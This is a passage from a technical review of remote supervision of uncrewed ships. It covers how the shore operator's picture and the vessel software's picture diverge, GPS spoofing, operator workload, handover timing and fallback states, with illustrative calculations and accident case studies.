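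Calling for help also took time. The operator who faced an engine fault soon realised that he needed the engineer. In the collision scenario, however, the operator believed he could deal with the problem himself, and he later admitted that he had called the captain late. He had no rule for when to call. The captain had the most authority but the least complete picture, having to work out the situation from the operator's account and the shared displays.

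The flags did let participants check several ships quickly, and some operators said they could sense that a situation was going to turn red.

These results show how a shore team can lose track of a ship, but not how often it would. Only one operator worked through each scenario, the software was unfinished, and technical faults affected some of the decisions. Participants had only about an hour of individual instruction and practice. The study had no comparison group on a conventional bridge, so some of the problems may have come from distance and others from unfamiliar equipment.

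Man and colleagues conclude that a shore centre should not copy a ship's bridge. Its operator starts with less awareness than an officer on watch, and so needs earlier alarms that show how a value is changing. *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, a trade opinion piece in Marine Technology News, reports that customers want a remote operations centre to match the clarity of a traditional bridge, however many vessels it manages. A centre could meet that demand without copying a bridge, since a clear display for six ships would probably look different from a clear display for one.

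Lynch's 2025 thesis lists everything that the operator of an uncrewed survey vessel would have to do. It uses hierarchical task analysis, which divides a goal into smaller and smaller steps until each is a single operation, such as checking a camera or changing the speed. Lynch built the list from training material, design documents and software tests, and three experts corrected it.

| Main task | Operations | Normal running | Abnormal situations |
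|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the survey | 193 | 44 | 149 |
| Oversee navigation | 149 | 9 | 140 |
| Monitor system alerts | 79 | 2 | 77 |
| Total | 421 | 55 | 366 |

Only 55 of the 421 operations are part of normal running (13% in the thesis's table, though its text gives 15%), and 71% of those 55 are checks. The operator is responsible for all three main tasks at once, yet has little to do by hand unless something goes wrong. Navigation is the clearest example, with nine operations for normal running and 140 for abnormal situations. The operator would rarely get to practise those 140 on a reliable vessel.

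Lynch then used a method for predicting human error, which goes through the operations one by one and asks what mistakes somebody could make in each. It produced 510 possible errors:

- 323 in actions, such as changing the heading when the speed needed changing
- 89 in checks
- 60 in selecting something, such as a backup sensor
- 29 in passing on information
- 9 in obtaining information

The largest single group consists of 166 omitted actions, such as failing to take manual control. Another 76 are omitted checks.

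These errors were predicted for a system still in development, not observed in practice. The totals depend on how finely the analysis divides the work. A check that an operator makes every few minutes counts once, and so does an emergency action that may never be necessary. Omitted actions account for 166 of the predicted errors, about a third, but their share in real operations could be different.

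The ratings of likelihood and severity are more useful for deciding what to fix. Lynch took them from documents written by experts on the system. About 94% of the errors received a low likelihood rating, but 77 of the 510 could endanger the vessel. These 77 include failing to check the CPA, the camera feeds or the navigational alerts. The MUNIN operator who missed an alarm made this general kind of error, although one case can't confirm the predicted likelihood.

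The list also shows when an operator would need sources outside the vessel. If the depth sensor fails, somebody has to look up the depth on a chart. If an environmental sensor gives a warning, the operator may have to ask the supervisor to estimate the conditions, and the estimate could be wrong. Lynch proposes prompts for many of these checks, including regular reminders to look at every camera. These reminders would help on a quiet watch but take up attention on a busy one.

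### Supervising several vessels

Moving one operator ashore for each vessel would not reduce the number of operators, so many plans assign several vessels to each operator. Man and Persson, who study future shore centres for electric vehicle ferries, also note that operators may have to supervise more than one ferry at a time.

The number of vessels an operator can manage depends on what each one needs from them. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes strategic control as giving instructions to a whole fleet. An operator can send new speeds to six ships in a few minutes but can't steer two ships through a harbour at once.

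The MUNIN workstation's plan for one operator to monitor six ships assumes open sea with little traffic. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the operator would spend about ten minutes on each ship and so inspect all six every hour. Each ship would then go uninspected for 50 minutes, in which it would cover ten nautical miles at 12 knots. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the plan is realistic, since current displays do not support monitoring even one uncrewed vessel well.

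Robotics researchers use a simple formula to estimate how many machines one person can look after. If each machine needs t minutes of attention and can then run safely for T minutes alone, the maximum is

N = T/t + 1

If each ship needs ten minutes of attention and can then run alone for 50 minutes, N is 6, as in the plan. If coastal traffic means the operator can leave a ship alone for only ten minutes, N falls to 2. Switching between ships also takes time, because the operator has to recall where each one is and what it is doing. If that takes two minutes per ship, each visit lasts 12 minutes, and the limit for the open sea falls from six ships to five.

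The formula assumes that problems arrive one at a time, but they may overlap. Suppose each of six ships needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others. When one ship needs help, the chance that at least one of the other five also does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Ships in the same storm would be more likely to need help together.

Remote supervision of cars raises the same problem. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which tests how one remote operator copes with simultaneous requests from several road vehicles, cites an unanswered question from earlier work about how many extra operators are needed when one person supervising N vehicles has to take over one of them. The remaining vehicles could need as many as N − 1 extra operators, which would eliminate the staff savings during the takeover.

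Controlled evidence from ships is scarce, but Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested 32 navigators and gamers in a simulator for *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, when they had little time to intervene, and when they had no decision-support system. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. Longer monitoring affected boredom but made only a small difference to performance, although a simulator session can't reproduce months of quiet watches.

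This is better evidence than the MUNIN trials on how the number of vessels affects operators, because the researchers varied that number deliberately. It shows that three vessels are harder to handle than one, but not that three are too many or how people would do with six.

Other studies have gone beyond three vessels, but to answer different questions. Murai, in *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, describes an experiment in which a captain monitored four vessels in replays of navigation data while an eye tracker followed his gaze. Because a replay can't respond to commands, the experiment tested monitoring but not intervention. *Foundation models on the bridge* includes a small study in which five people overrode a real vessel while imagining they were responsible for ten ferries. Only one of the ten was real, so the study can't show whether a person could manage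 them all.

Companies are now trying to reduce the demands on the operator's attention by showing less information. In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, Krogness describes a system from the SEAMLESS project, which its partners demonstrated in the Oslofjord in May 2026. The crew ashore normally sees only the most important information about each ship. If a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to show that ship in full. If several ships have problems at once, another crew ashore takes over responsibility.

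Krogness reports that three ships in everyday operation share one chief engineer, who works from a remote centre, while the navigators and captains are still on board. The project's partners want approval to move the navigators ashore first and the captains later.

Showing detail only when a ship is in difficulty reduces the operator's workload on a normal day, but the operator then has to build most of the picture after the trouble has started. A second crew would start with even less information. The system must also detect the difficulty before it shows the detail. In the harbour approach, the display might stay in its reduced form until the ferry turned. The operator, who expects the turn, needs to be able to open the full view without waiting for an alert.

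## How the two pictures come to disagree

The vessel's picture and the operator's can disagree in five ways. One picture may lack an object that the other includes (coverage) or rest on older data (age). They may identify the same object differently (meaning) or predict different movements for it (projection). The operator may also be wrong about the vessel itself, such as its mode or what it has detected (beliefs about the other party). Several of these can occur at once, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, sharper video can show the operator a boat that was missing from the screen, but it won't reveal that the vessel's software has missed the same boat.

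### Coverage and age

The unlit wooden boat in the harbour approach is a coverage gap, because only the vessel's camera has detected it. Large ships can also disappear from one picture. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reports that some tankers in the Gulf region stopped showing up on AIS after the war in Iran began in late February 2026. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which advises merchant ships in the region, warned in an 11 March advisory that traffic counts based on AIS may leave out such ships. An uncrewed vessel nearby could still detect them on radar, but an operator whose chart shows only AIS would not see them.

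The operator's display can also make the two pictures disagree. If it hides uncertain detections to reduce clutter, the vessel may steer around a boat that never appears on the screen, and the turn will look like a fault to the operator.

Age is harder to notice because old data looks the same as new data. Small craft with the simpler type of AIS equipment typically broadcast their position every 30 seconds, and at 20 knots a boat covers about 310 m in that time. The vessel's radar updates every few seconds, so it may show a turn well before the operator's AIS chart does.

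A slow data link also adds delay. *Future of Maritime Autonomy* (Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam, 2022) describes a workshop with 60 navigation students at a British university, where one group pointed out that weather or geography could delay commands and leave a remote crew with less time to react.

Some displays hide the delay by moving each ship's symbol forward at the ship's last known course and speed. If a ship at 16 knots turns 45 degrees just after the last update, a minute later its symbol will be almost 380 m from its real position.

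The operator's other sources can also be out of date. A ten-minute-old message from the traffic service may describe a plan that another ship's master has since dropped, while the autonomous vessel's radar shows what that ship is doing now.

### Meaning and projection

A tug towing a barge on a long cable shows how two pictures can contain the same objects and still differ. The vessel's software may track the tug and the barge as separate ships, 300 m apart with clear water between them, and plan a course through the gap if the closest point of approach to each is within limits. An experienced operator recognises the tug's towing lights, or the diamond shape it displays by day, and knows that a cable connects the two. Comparing positions on the two charts would not reveal the problem, because the positions match.

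The software and the operator may label the same object differently, which is dangerous when the labels would lead to different actions. If the software labels an object "small obstacle" and the operator sees a kayak, but both would keep the same distance from it, the disagreement is harmless.

The vessel's software and its operator can identify an object the same way but project different movements for it, as with the ferry, whose turn only the operator expects. Their projections of the vessel's own next move can also differ. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Ineffective bridge resource management, distraction contributed to boxship's collision with Leeuwin* describes a similar problem on a crewed container ship. The two pilots and the ship's crew were on the same bridge and could talk to each other, but they had no shared mental model of the actions the passage required, and they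 failed to adequately monitor or challenge the ship's turn and its position in the channel. An operator ashore has to work out the software's planned turn from a screen, which may not show it.

### Beliefs about the vessel

Suppose the operator sees the wooden boat on the video feed but does nothing, assuming the software has detected it too. If the software has missed it, the vessel will not steer around the boat, even though the operator's picture of the harbour is correct.

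Displays often make this mistake easy. In *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, Arholm (2019) cites Endsley's finding that many displays give little information about the automation's state or its ability to handle what comes next. Lynch and colleagues note that people may also not know the automation's limits, and so not know when to take back control.

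A US Navy test in California on 23 June 2025 shows how quickly a wrong belief about a boat's mode can cause an accident. DefenseScoop reported that the Navy stopped the test early and asked the Coast Guard and harbour patrol to help rescue a towboat captain from the water. The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes at length.

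According to Manson, support boats were towing self-driving boats out to sea. The self-driving boats had their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off when an operator on the dock accidentally sent one of them a message that released the safety lock on that mode. Once on, the autonomy software had to keep the boat 80 m from all other objects, but the boat was still tied to its towboat. The self-driving boat sped away, slowed down and crossed back and forth in front of the towboat, which capsized. The captain had no way to take control. Another crew pulled him from the water about three minutes after the trouble started.

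If this account is right, the two pictures disagreed in two ways at once. The people believed the autonomy was off when it was on, and the software treated the towboat as an obstacle, though everyone present knew it was there to help. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

The Navy has not published a full explanation. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) also attributes the accident to an inadvertent command, but Manson's book is the source for the details of the lock and the 80 m rule.

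In a second accident a month later, one drone boat stalled during a test and another ran into its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reports that officials were trying to fix a software problem on the stalled boat at the time, so they knew it was not moving. It isn't clear whether the other boat's software failed to detect the stalled boat, predicted that it would move on, or detected it correctly and steered badly, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether the two pictures disagreed, or how. One anonymous source told Reuters that software failures and human error combined to cause both accidents, including failed communication between the onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

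### The Cruise robotaxi

Investigators have published more about a road accident in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the software's response. According to Carrier Management (2024), the taxi detected the first collision and slowed slightly, but hit the woman a fraction of a second later. Its left wheel ran over her before it stopped.

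The software then lost track of her. Most of her body was outside the lidar's view. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, a camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track her. It also classified the frontal collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over to the curb after a side impact, so the car drove on for about 20 feet at 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. The car was already in the lane next to the curb, but the software did not recognize this because its estimate of the car's location was wrong.

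The software's picture therefore had a coverage gap, a wrong classification and a wrong position. At 7.7 mph, a car covers 20 feet in less than two seconds, so a remote supervisor would have had almost no chance to stop it. A supervisor who received only the label "side impact" would also have had no reason to stop the car, since pulling over is a sensible response to a side impact.

Fallback states on ships have the same weakness. A vessel that holds position keeps its thrusters running, which is safe beside a drifting log but not beside a swimmer. Choosing a safe state therefore depends on correctly understanding what has just happened.

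People away from the scene also had an incomplete picture. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but left out that it had then dragged her. Regulators with no other source could not have known about the omission.

### When both pictures are wrong

Disagreement at least gives the operator a reason to look again. If both pictures contain the same mistake, nothing prompts a check.

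Suppose the vessel misses a hazard with probability p, and so does the operator. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss it is p². If their misses have a correlation of ρ, it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The added term is the covariance, which measures how much the misses tend to occur together. As an illustration, suppose each side misses a tenth of hazards (p = 0.1). If the misses are independent, both sides miss 0.01 of hazards, or 10 in every 1,000. If the correlation is ρ = 0.5, they both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 55 in every 1,000.

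The operator matters most when the vessel has missed a hazard. If their misses are independent, the operator would catch 90% of those hazards, but only 45% if the misses have a correlation ρ of 0.5. If both halve their miss rate from 0.1 to 0.05 while ρ stays at 0.5, they still both miss the same 26 hazards in 1,000, more than twice as many as the independent pair with the original miss rate.

An operator who sees only the vessel's feed is likely to have a picture that closely matches the vessel's. If the feed consists of processed tracks, a boat that the detector missed is also missing from the operator's screen. Raw video is better because a person may notice a boat that the detector did not, but fog, glare or salt on the lens degrades the image for both the operator and the detector.

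People also tend to accept what automation tells them. Arholm reviews several experiments on this:

- In a simulated flight task, participants with an automated aid did worse overall than those without one when the aid made mistakes, even though their training had warned them not to trust it completely.
- In another experiment, pilots relied too heavily on automation more often than students did, although the task had nothing to do with flying.
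- In a maritime study with 12 participants, all but one of those without specific training failed to notice an automation failure that set off no alarm.

Arholm also cites research showing that people detect fewer failures as automation becomes more reliable. A vessel that is nearly always right may therefore have the least attentive supervisor when it does make an error. Humr and colleagues add that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, can keep a mistaken mental model in place. A display that repeats the vessel's error looks like evidence for that model.

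### Interference with satellite positioning

Interference with GPS and similar systems has put wrong positions into many ships' pictures at once. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals so that a receiver can't calculate its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver reports a false position as if it were correct. The two often occur together. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* that jamming first makes the receiver lose the real satellites. The receiver then searches for anything that looks like a satellite signal and locks on to the stronger fake signal.

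A false position spreads through the ship because many instruments use it. In October 2025, JMIC (2025) reported interference with electronic charts, radar plotting aids, AIS and distress radio equipment in the waters it monitors. AIS then broadcasts the false position by radio to nearby ships and shore authorities (Kassas, *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*).

The operator of an uncrewed vessel could therefore check its reported position against shore AIS, find that the two match and wrongly conclude that the position is correct. The two match because both come from the same spoofed receiver. The vessel's radar would still correctly measure where other ships are relative to the hull, so the vessel might avoid all of them and run onto a shoal.

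Hunt reports that the shipping intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 ships with disrupted navigation in and around the Gulf on 28 February 2026. Some appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. The data company Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 1,735 events on 655 vessels by 3 March, typically lasting three to four hours. By early May, JMIC described the interference as sporadic and below its March level, but an expert told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming had affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* reports that Windward counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day worldwide from July to September. Some of these figures are counts of ships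 and others are counts of events, so they don't form a single trend.

Some false positions are easy to spot because the ship's reported speed is impossible. On 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach in California radioed the traffic service to report GPS outages. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, reconstruct the event from AIS records. One container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, and another vessel's AIS broadcasts stopped for nearly an hour. The most likely cause was a planned military GPS test. The weather was clear and all the ships reached port safely. These ships had crews aboard to report the problem by voice, but an uncrewed ship could report it only if its software detected the fault.

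Patterns across many ships can also reveal spoofing. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that near the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, tracking data showed ships travelling in long straight lines that they had not sailed.

A slow drift is much harder to notice. In a ship simulator, Palbar Misas and colleagues shifted the GPS position by 300 m every two minutes as student teams sailed past Land's End, equivalent to an unexplained current of about 5 knots. On average, the students took eight minutes to notice, by which time the error was 1.2 km. The error was visible throughout on the electronic chart, where the radar image of the coast no longer lined up with the charted coastline. Even students who noticed in less than three minutes struggled to work out the direction of the error. Several teams did not think to check the radar or gyrocompass, although the researchers expect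 experienced mariners to check them sooner.

A false position broadcast by another ship can also enter a vessel's own tracks. A steady false offset of 1.2 km to the north would still pass NavEYE's matching rule if speed and course agreed. If the broadcast position jumped several miles, the match would fail, and the chart would show the ship's name in the wrong place and an unidentified echo where the ship actually was.

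An equipment fault can have the same effect as interference. gCaptain's *Near grounding incident in Great Barrier Reef attributed to GPS malfunction* describes a ship whose faulty GPS unit put the wrong position on its chart display, its radars and its AIS. The ship came within 200 m of a reef that ships normally pass at about 1,500 m. A navigation light on the reef, which did not depend on GPS, exposed the error. The pilot noticed that the light was showing red, which it does only towards ships in the danger area, and ordered a turn.

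Serious accidents are few compared with the number of affected ships. Faragher counts two groundings and one collision from interference in 2025. One suspected case is the container ship MSC Antonia, which ran aground in the Red Sea that May. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that several independent analyses point to spoofing, but the ship's operator has not confirmed it. The affected ships all had crews who could look outside, so the low accident count is not good evidence of how uncrewed ships would fare.

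### Measuring the gap

To measure how far the two pictures differ, researchers need to know what was actually there, which is easiest in a simulator. Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique to measure the operator's picture. Researchers freeze the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blank the screens and ask questions such as which vessels are within a mile, which of them requires action and where the ferry will be in three minutes. They then score the answers against the simulator's record.

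Researchers can use the same freeze to test the vessel. Its log at that moment contains its tracks, labels, predicted movements and planned course, which they can score against the same record. They can also test the operator's beliefs about the vessel by asking what it has detected and which mode it is in. The correct answers to these two questions are in the log, even if the log's description of the sea is wrong.

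Scoring both sides shows how many errors they share. Suppose the researchers score 200 items, and the vessel and the operator each get 180 right. These made-up results use the same probabilities as before:

| Result | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 162 | 171 |
| Only the vessel right | 18 | 9 |
| Only the operator right | 18 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 11 |

The vessel and the operator each score 90% in both columns, so their separate averages are the same whether their errors are independent or correlated. Comparing the operator's answers directly with the vessel's log would also be misleading. If wrong answers count as matching when both miss the same hazard, agreement rises from 82% with independent errors to 91% with correlated ones, even though the vessel and operator then miss over five times as many hazards together.

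Some items are harder to score than others. Scoring a position requires a tolerance, such as 200 m, and changing it can change the result. To score meaning, experts may have to judge whether two labels would lead to the same action. Freezing the simulation also interrupts the task and tests memory, although a real operator could look at the screen again. In the distributed view of SA, information on that screen is part of the system's awareness whether or not the operator remembers it.

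Researchers often use less disruptive measures, such as eye tracking and questionnaires. Arholm used both to measure the awareness of 13 men with maritime experience, who each monitored one, three or six simulated vessels. Those with three or six vessels rated their own awareness lower and their workload higher than those with one, but the groups were very small. On a questionnaire, people also can't report missing something they never knew was there, and an eye tracker records where they looked but not what they understood.

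Arholm scored only the operators, and the NavEYE researchers scored only the software. Other researchers may have scored both on the same scene, but neither of these studies did, so neither can provide a value for ρ.

Even a perfect awareness score would not guarantee a safe outcome. In a second exercise by Palbar Misas and colleagues, a ship lost control of its rudder and engine on the way into port. The students had good awareness to the end, but the ship was turning too fast and had too much momentum for anyone to prevent the collision.

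## Handing over control between vessel and operator

A handover is a planned or requested transfer of control from the vessel's software to the operator, from the operator back to the software, or from one operator to another. The most urgent handovers begin when the software can't handle a situation and alerts the operator, who has to work out what is happening while the vessel keeps moving.

### The steps and the time available

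Suppose the survey vessel is in open water when its sensors first detect a small boat 1.5 miles ahead. The two are closing at 20 knots, so if neither turns or slows down, they will meet in 1.5/20 of an hour, or 4.5 minutes. The handover then has six steps:

1. The software recognises its limit. It needs several radar sweeps or camera images to establish a track, and then has to work out that none of its own manoeuvres is acceptable.
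2. It sends an alert to the Remote Operations Centre (ROC).
3. The operator gets oriented, which means finding out which vessel the alert concerns, what it has detected, what else is nearby and what the vessel is doing at the moment.
4. The operator decides what to do.
5. The operator sends a command over the data link.
6. The vessel turns or slows down, and moves far enough out of the boat's path to pass it safely.

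The handover works only if

time available > recognition + alert + orientation + decision + command + response

If it takes 30 seconds to classify the boat and alert the operator, and 90 seconds to complete the manoeuvre, the operator has 2.5 minutes for steps 3 to 5. These figures are only illustrative, and a large cargo ship could need several minutes for the manoeuvre alone.

The operator's share is very sensitive to detection range and speed, because the other steps take just as long when there is less time:

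| First detection | Closing speed | Time to collision | Left for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 miles | 10 knots | 9 min | 7 min |
| 1.5 miles | 20 knots | 4.5 min | 2.5 min |
| 1.5 miles | 30 knots | 3 min | 1 min |
| 0.75 miles | 20 knots | 2.25 min | 15 s |
| 0.5 miles | 20 knots | 1.5 min | Nothing (30 s too short) |

Halving the detection range from 1.5 to 0.75 miles cuts the operator's share by nine-tenths.

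The software can give the operator more time by slowing the vessel as it sends the alert. If the vessel contributes 8 of the 20 knots of closing speed and slows to 3, the closing speed falls to 15 knots and the operator has about 3.8 minutes instead of 2.5. The real gain would be smaller, because a vessel takes time to slow down and responds less well to its rudder at low speed.

### How long operators need

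Rødseth and Wennersberg express the time condition with two quantities. TMR is the longest time an operator needs to gain enough awareness to control the ship safely. TDL is the shortest time over which the automation can reliably predict that it won't need the operator. They consider it safe to leave the automation in control only while TDL is longer than TMR. In the example, TDL is in effect the 2.5 minutes' notice the operator gets.

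Rødseth and Wennersberg think an operator in a ROC very likely needs less than a minute to take over. Nobody measured this figure in a ROC. It rests partly on driving experiments in which seven seconds seemed to be enough to take over a car, and they acknowledge that gaining awareness of a ship's situation is a different process. For a crew asleep on board, with nobody ashore as backup, they give 20 minutes as an example.

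Captains of ordinary ships have long had to take over at short notice. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) asked them how long it takes. A junior officer usually runs the bridge and calls the captain when a situation becomes dangerous or a procedure requires it. The researchers reason that, from the captain's point of view, the ship has been running autonomously until that call.

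Forty-seven qualified captains filled in an online questionnaire developed with marine officers. Of these, 38 had received emergency calls, about 11 each on average over their careers. The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. More experienced captains were no faster (the correlation with experience was −0.007).

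For their most recent emergency call, the captains reported taking an average of 3.2 minutes to gain awareness and take control, with 10.3 minutes available. For their most stressful call, they reported taking 3.1 minutes, with 8.1 available. The time condition has to hold on every call, and these averages, though they suggest a comfortable margin, don't show how often it failed. The ship also has to manoeuvre within that margin. The longest estimate for an emergency was 10 minutes, and nine of the 47 captains said 5 minutes. A container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 miles in 5 minutes.

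The results come from the memories of a small group, of whom only 37 answered every question. They also include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a console doesn't have to make. Wróbel and colleagues cite other studies estimating that somebody already in the control room needs around 20 seconds or more to take over safely.

A captain arriving on the bridge can look out of the windows and ask the officer what is going on, but an operator taking over an uncrewed vessel has no officer there to ask. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective. Only 18 rated the bridge's alarms and messages as effective, and 11 found them ineffective.

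Each estimate of the operator's time implies a minimum detection range. At a closing speed of 20 knots, with two minutes for the other steps, the ranges are:

| Estimate | Operator's time | Detection range needed |
|---|---|---|
| ROC operator (Rødseth and Wennersberg) | 1 min | 1.0 mile |
| Captain in an emergency, average (Wróbel and colleagues) | 2.9 min | 1.6 miles |
| Captain in an emergency, longest (Wróbel and colleagues) | 10 min | 4.0 miles |
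| Sleeping crew (Rødseth and Wennersberg) | 20 min | 7.3 miles |

If a boat were first detected at 1.5 miles, the average captain would be slightly too late and the ROC operator would have a minute and a half to spare. Rødseth and Wennersberg think 20 minutes' notice may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. It isn't feasible for a small vessel that has to detect small boats, because its low antenna limits its radar range to about 6.6 miles at best.

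Simulator experiments are a better test of handovers than a survey, because researchers can vary the available time and record what people do. In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, participants performed worse when they had little time to intervene. But a time limit that works in one simulator may be wrong for a centre with different displays and slower ships, so each centre would have to measure its own.

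### Why a request can come too late

The calculation so far starts when the sensors detect the boat. If they never detect it, nothing prompts the software to alert anyone, and the operator's 2.5 minutes do not start.

The software can also be wrong about whether it is still within its limits. If its operational design domain (ODD) covers only certain waters, a vessel with a spoofed satellite position may have left them while the software still calculates that it is inside. In the harbour approach, the software is within all its limits, and no designer would have listed "a ferry that is about to turn" as a condition for handing control to a human.

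The International Maritime Organization's (IMO) *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Under the code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its ODD, and the vessel should raise an alert when a critical system leaves its ODD or is about to. This is practical for conditions the vessel can measure, such as wind speed or the quality of the data link, but it doesn't help with those that the vessel can't measure or that the designers did not think of.

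When Wróbel and colleagues asked captains in their survey for the most frequent reasons for a call to the bridge, nobody mentioned fire. Fire came up only when they asked about the most stressful calls. A designer who asks experts for a list of situations the software can't handle could miss a rare emergency in the same way.

Even after the software detects a problem, it may wait before sending an alert. Each further radar sweep makes a track more reliable, so waiting reduces false alarms. But if the antenna turns once every 2.5 seconds, ten more sweeps use up 25 of the operator's 150 seconds. Human officers may also wait too long before calling the captain. In a survey, captains most often named collision avoidance as their most stressful situation, although they had probably dealt with it many times. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that officers had called the captains too late, but this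 is only an inference because the survey did not check when each officer first noticed the danger.

One way to prevent late requests is to hand over control before there is anything to avoid. Rødseth and Wennersberg propose giving the automation sole control only in the part of its ODD where it can still give the operator enough warning. They call this part the constrained autonomy domain. In the rest of the ODD, the automation can steer, but an operator has to watch continuously. Outside the ODD, the operator is in control.

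A vessel may be designed to operate in fog even where small boats can be detected only within half a mile. At a closing speed of 20 knots, an operator who waits for an alert has no time left to act. Somebody must therefore already be watching when the vessel enters the fog, even though it may be within its operational design domain (ODD).

### What a fallback state can do in traffic

If nobody takes control in time, the vessel enters a fallback state, such as stopping or holding position. The software has to start this manoeuvre early enough to finish it, which in the example means no later than three minutes after first detecting the boat, when 90 seconds remain. An operator who takes control just before that deadline could start a turn as the vessel begins to stop, so taking control should cancel the automatic response.

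IMO describes a ship as being in a "degraded state" when one of its systems is outside its ODD but the ship as a whole can still operate within its operational envelope, meaning the capabilities and limits of the whole ship. If the ship can't stay within that envelope, IMO says it should enter a predefined fallback state and notify its crew and operators. Contingency plans apply if the fallback state is not enough. A ship that has left its envelope without reaching a fallback state, for example because it failed to detect that it had left, may be in an "unsafe state", which could directly cause an accident.

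A fallback state is not necessarily the safest possible condition. IMO's standard is that it should not result in an intolerable risk, and Rødseth and Wennersberg point out that this is in general not the minimum risk. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one fallback state, since each works in some places and not in others:

| Fallback state | Where it helps | What can go wrong |
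|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Most waters, while the operator gets oriented | Weaker steering |
| Stop and drift | Open water | Wind or current carries the vessel into danger |
| Hold position with thrusters | Sheltered water with little traffic | The vessel blocks a channel |
| Anchor | Shallow water outside shipping lanes | Deep water or cables on the seabed |
| Go to a planned waiting area | Harbour approaches | The vessel needs working sensors and a correct position |

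In the ferry example with a three-mile starting distance, the closest point of approach (CPA) depends heavily on when the uncrewed vessel stops. If the vessel keeps going after the ferry turns, the CPA is 0.23 miles. If it could stop instantly when the ferry turns, the CPA would be 1.27 miles. If it stopped ten minutes after the turn, the CPA would be 0.33 miles, only slightly more than if it had not stopped.

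Stopping can also be dangerous. Suppose an uncrewed vessel is crossing a shipping lane at 8 knots. A cargo ship is approaching along the lane at 16 knots, 2 miles to one side, on a track 0.2 miles ahead of the vessel. If both carry on, they will pass about 0.7 miles apart. Now suppose the data link fails and the vessel stops after a minute and a half. It is then on the cargo ship's track, 1.6 miles ahead of the ship, which will arrive in six minutes. A better fallback would be to finish crossing the lane and stop on the other side, but the software can do that only if the vessel's sensors and steering still work.

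A vessel that stops still has duties to other ships. Under the collision rules, a vessel that has stopped without anchoring, mooring or running aground is still "underway". It must keep a lookout, and it may have to give way. If the software entered the fallback state because it couldn't judge the encounter, it can't reliably carry out those duties. Other crews may not understand why the vessel has stopped, so somebody has to tell them by radio.

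### Returning control to the vessel

Handing control back to the software can be harder than it looks. It seems easier than taking control because there is usually no emergency, but the operator may know something that isn't in the software's data.

In the harbour approach, suppose the operator takes control, slows the vessel and steers around the wooden boat, then hands control back before the ferry has turned. The software still calculates that the ferry will pass down the port side, so it returns the vessel to normal speed and heads for the place where the ferry is about to cross. The operator had slowed down in response to the message from the vessel traffic service (VTS), but the software never received that message, and the lower speed ended with the handover.

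The operator can avoid this by keeping control until the ferry has turned and the vessel's tracker has registered the new course. This is the simplest solution, but it takes up operator time that other vessels may need.

Alternatively, the operator can give the software a temporary speed limit or close an area on the chart. The restriction then has to end at the right time. If a closed area reopens at a quarter past six and the ferry is ten minutes late, the vessel may set off just as the ferry turns. If the area stays closed until somebody reopens it, a forgotten restriction could block the channel all evening. Tying the restriction to the ferry's track would be better, as long as the tracker doesn't lose the ferry. Before handing over control, the operator should check that the software's planned course has changed.

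Returning control to the software halfway through a manoeuvre carries a further risk. The collision rules require a vessel to keep checking that its avoiding action is working until the other vessel is finally past and clear. If the operator has turned to starboard and hands over too soon, the software may calculate that the danger is gone and turn the vessel back towards its route. The other vessel's crew would then see two contradictory turns in quick succession.

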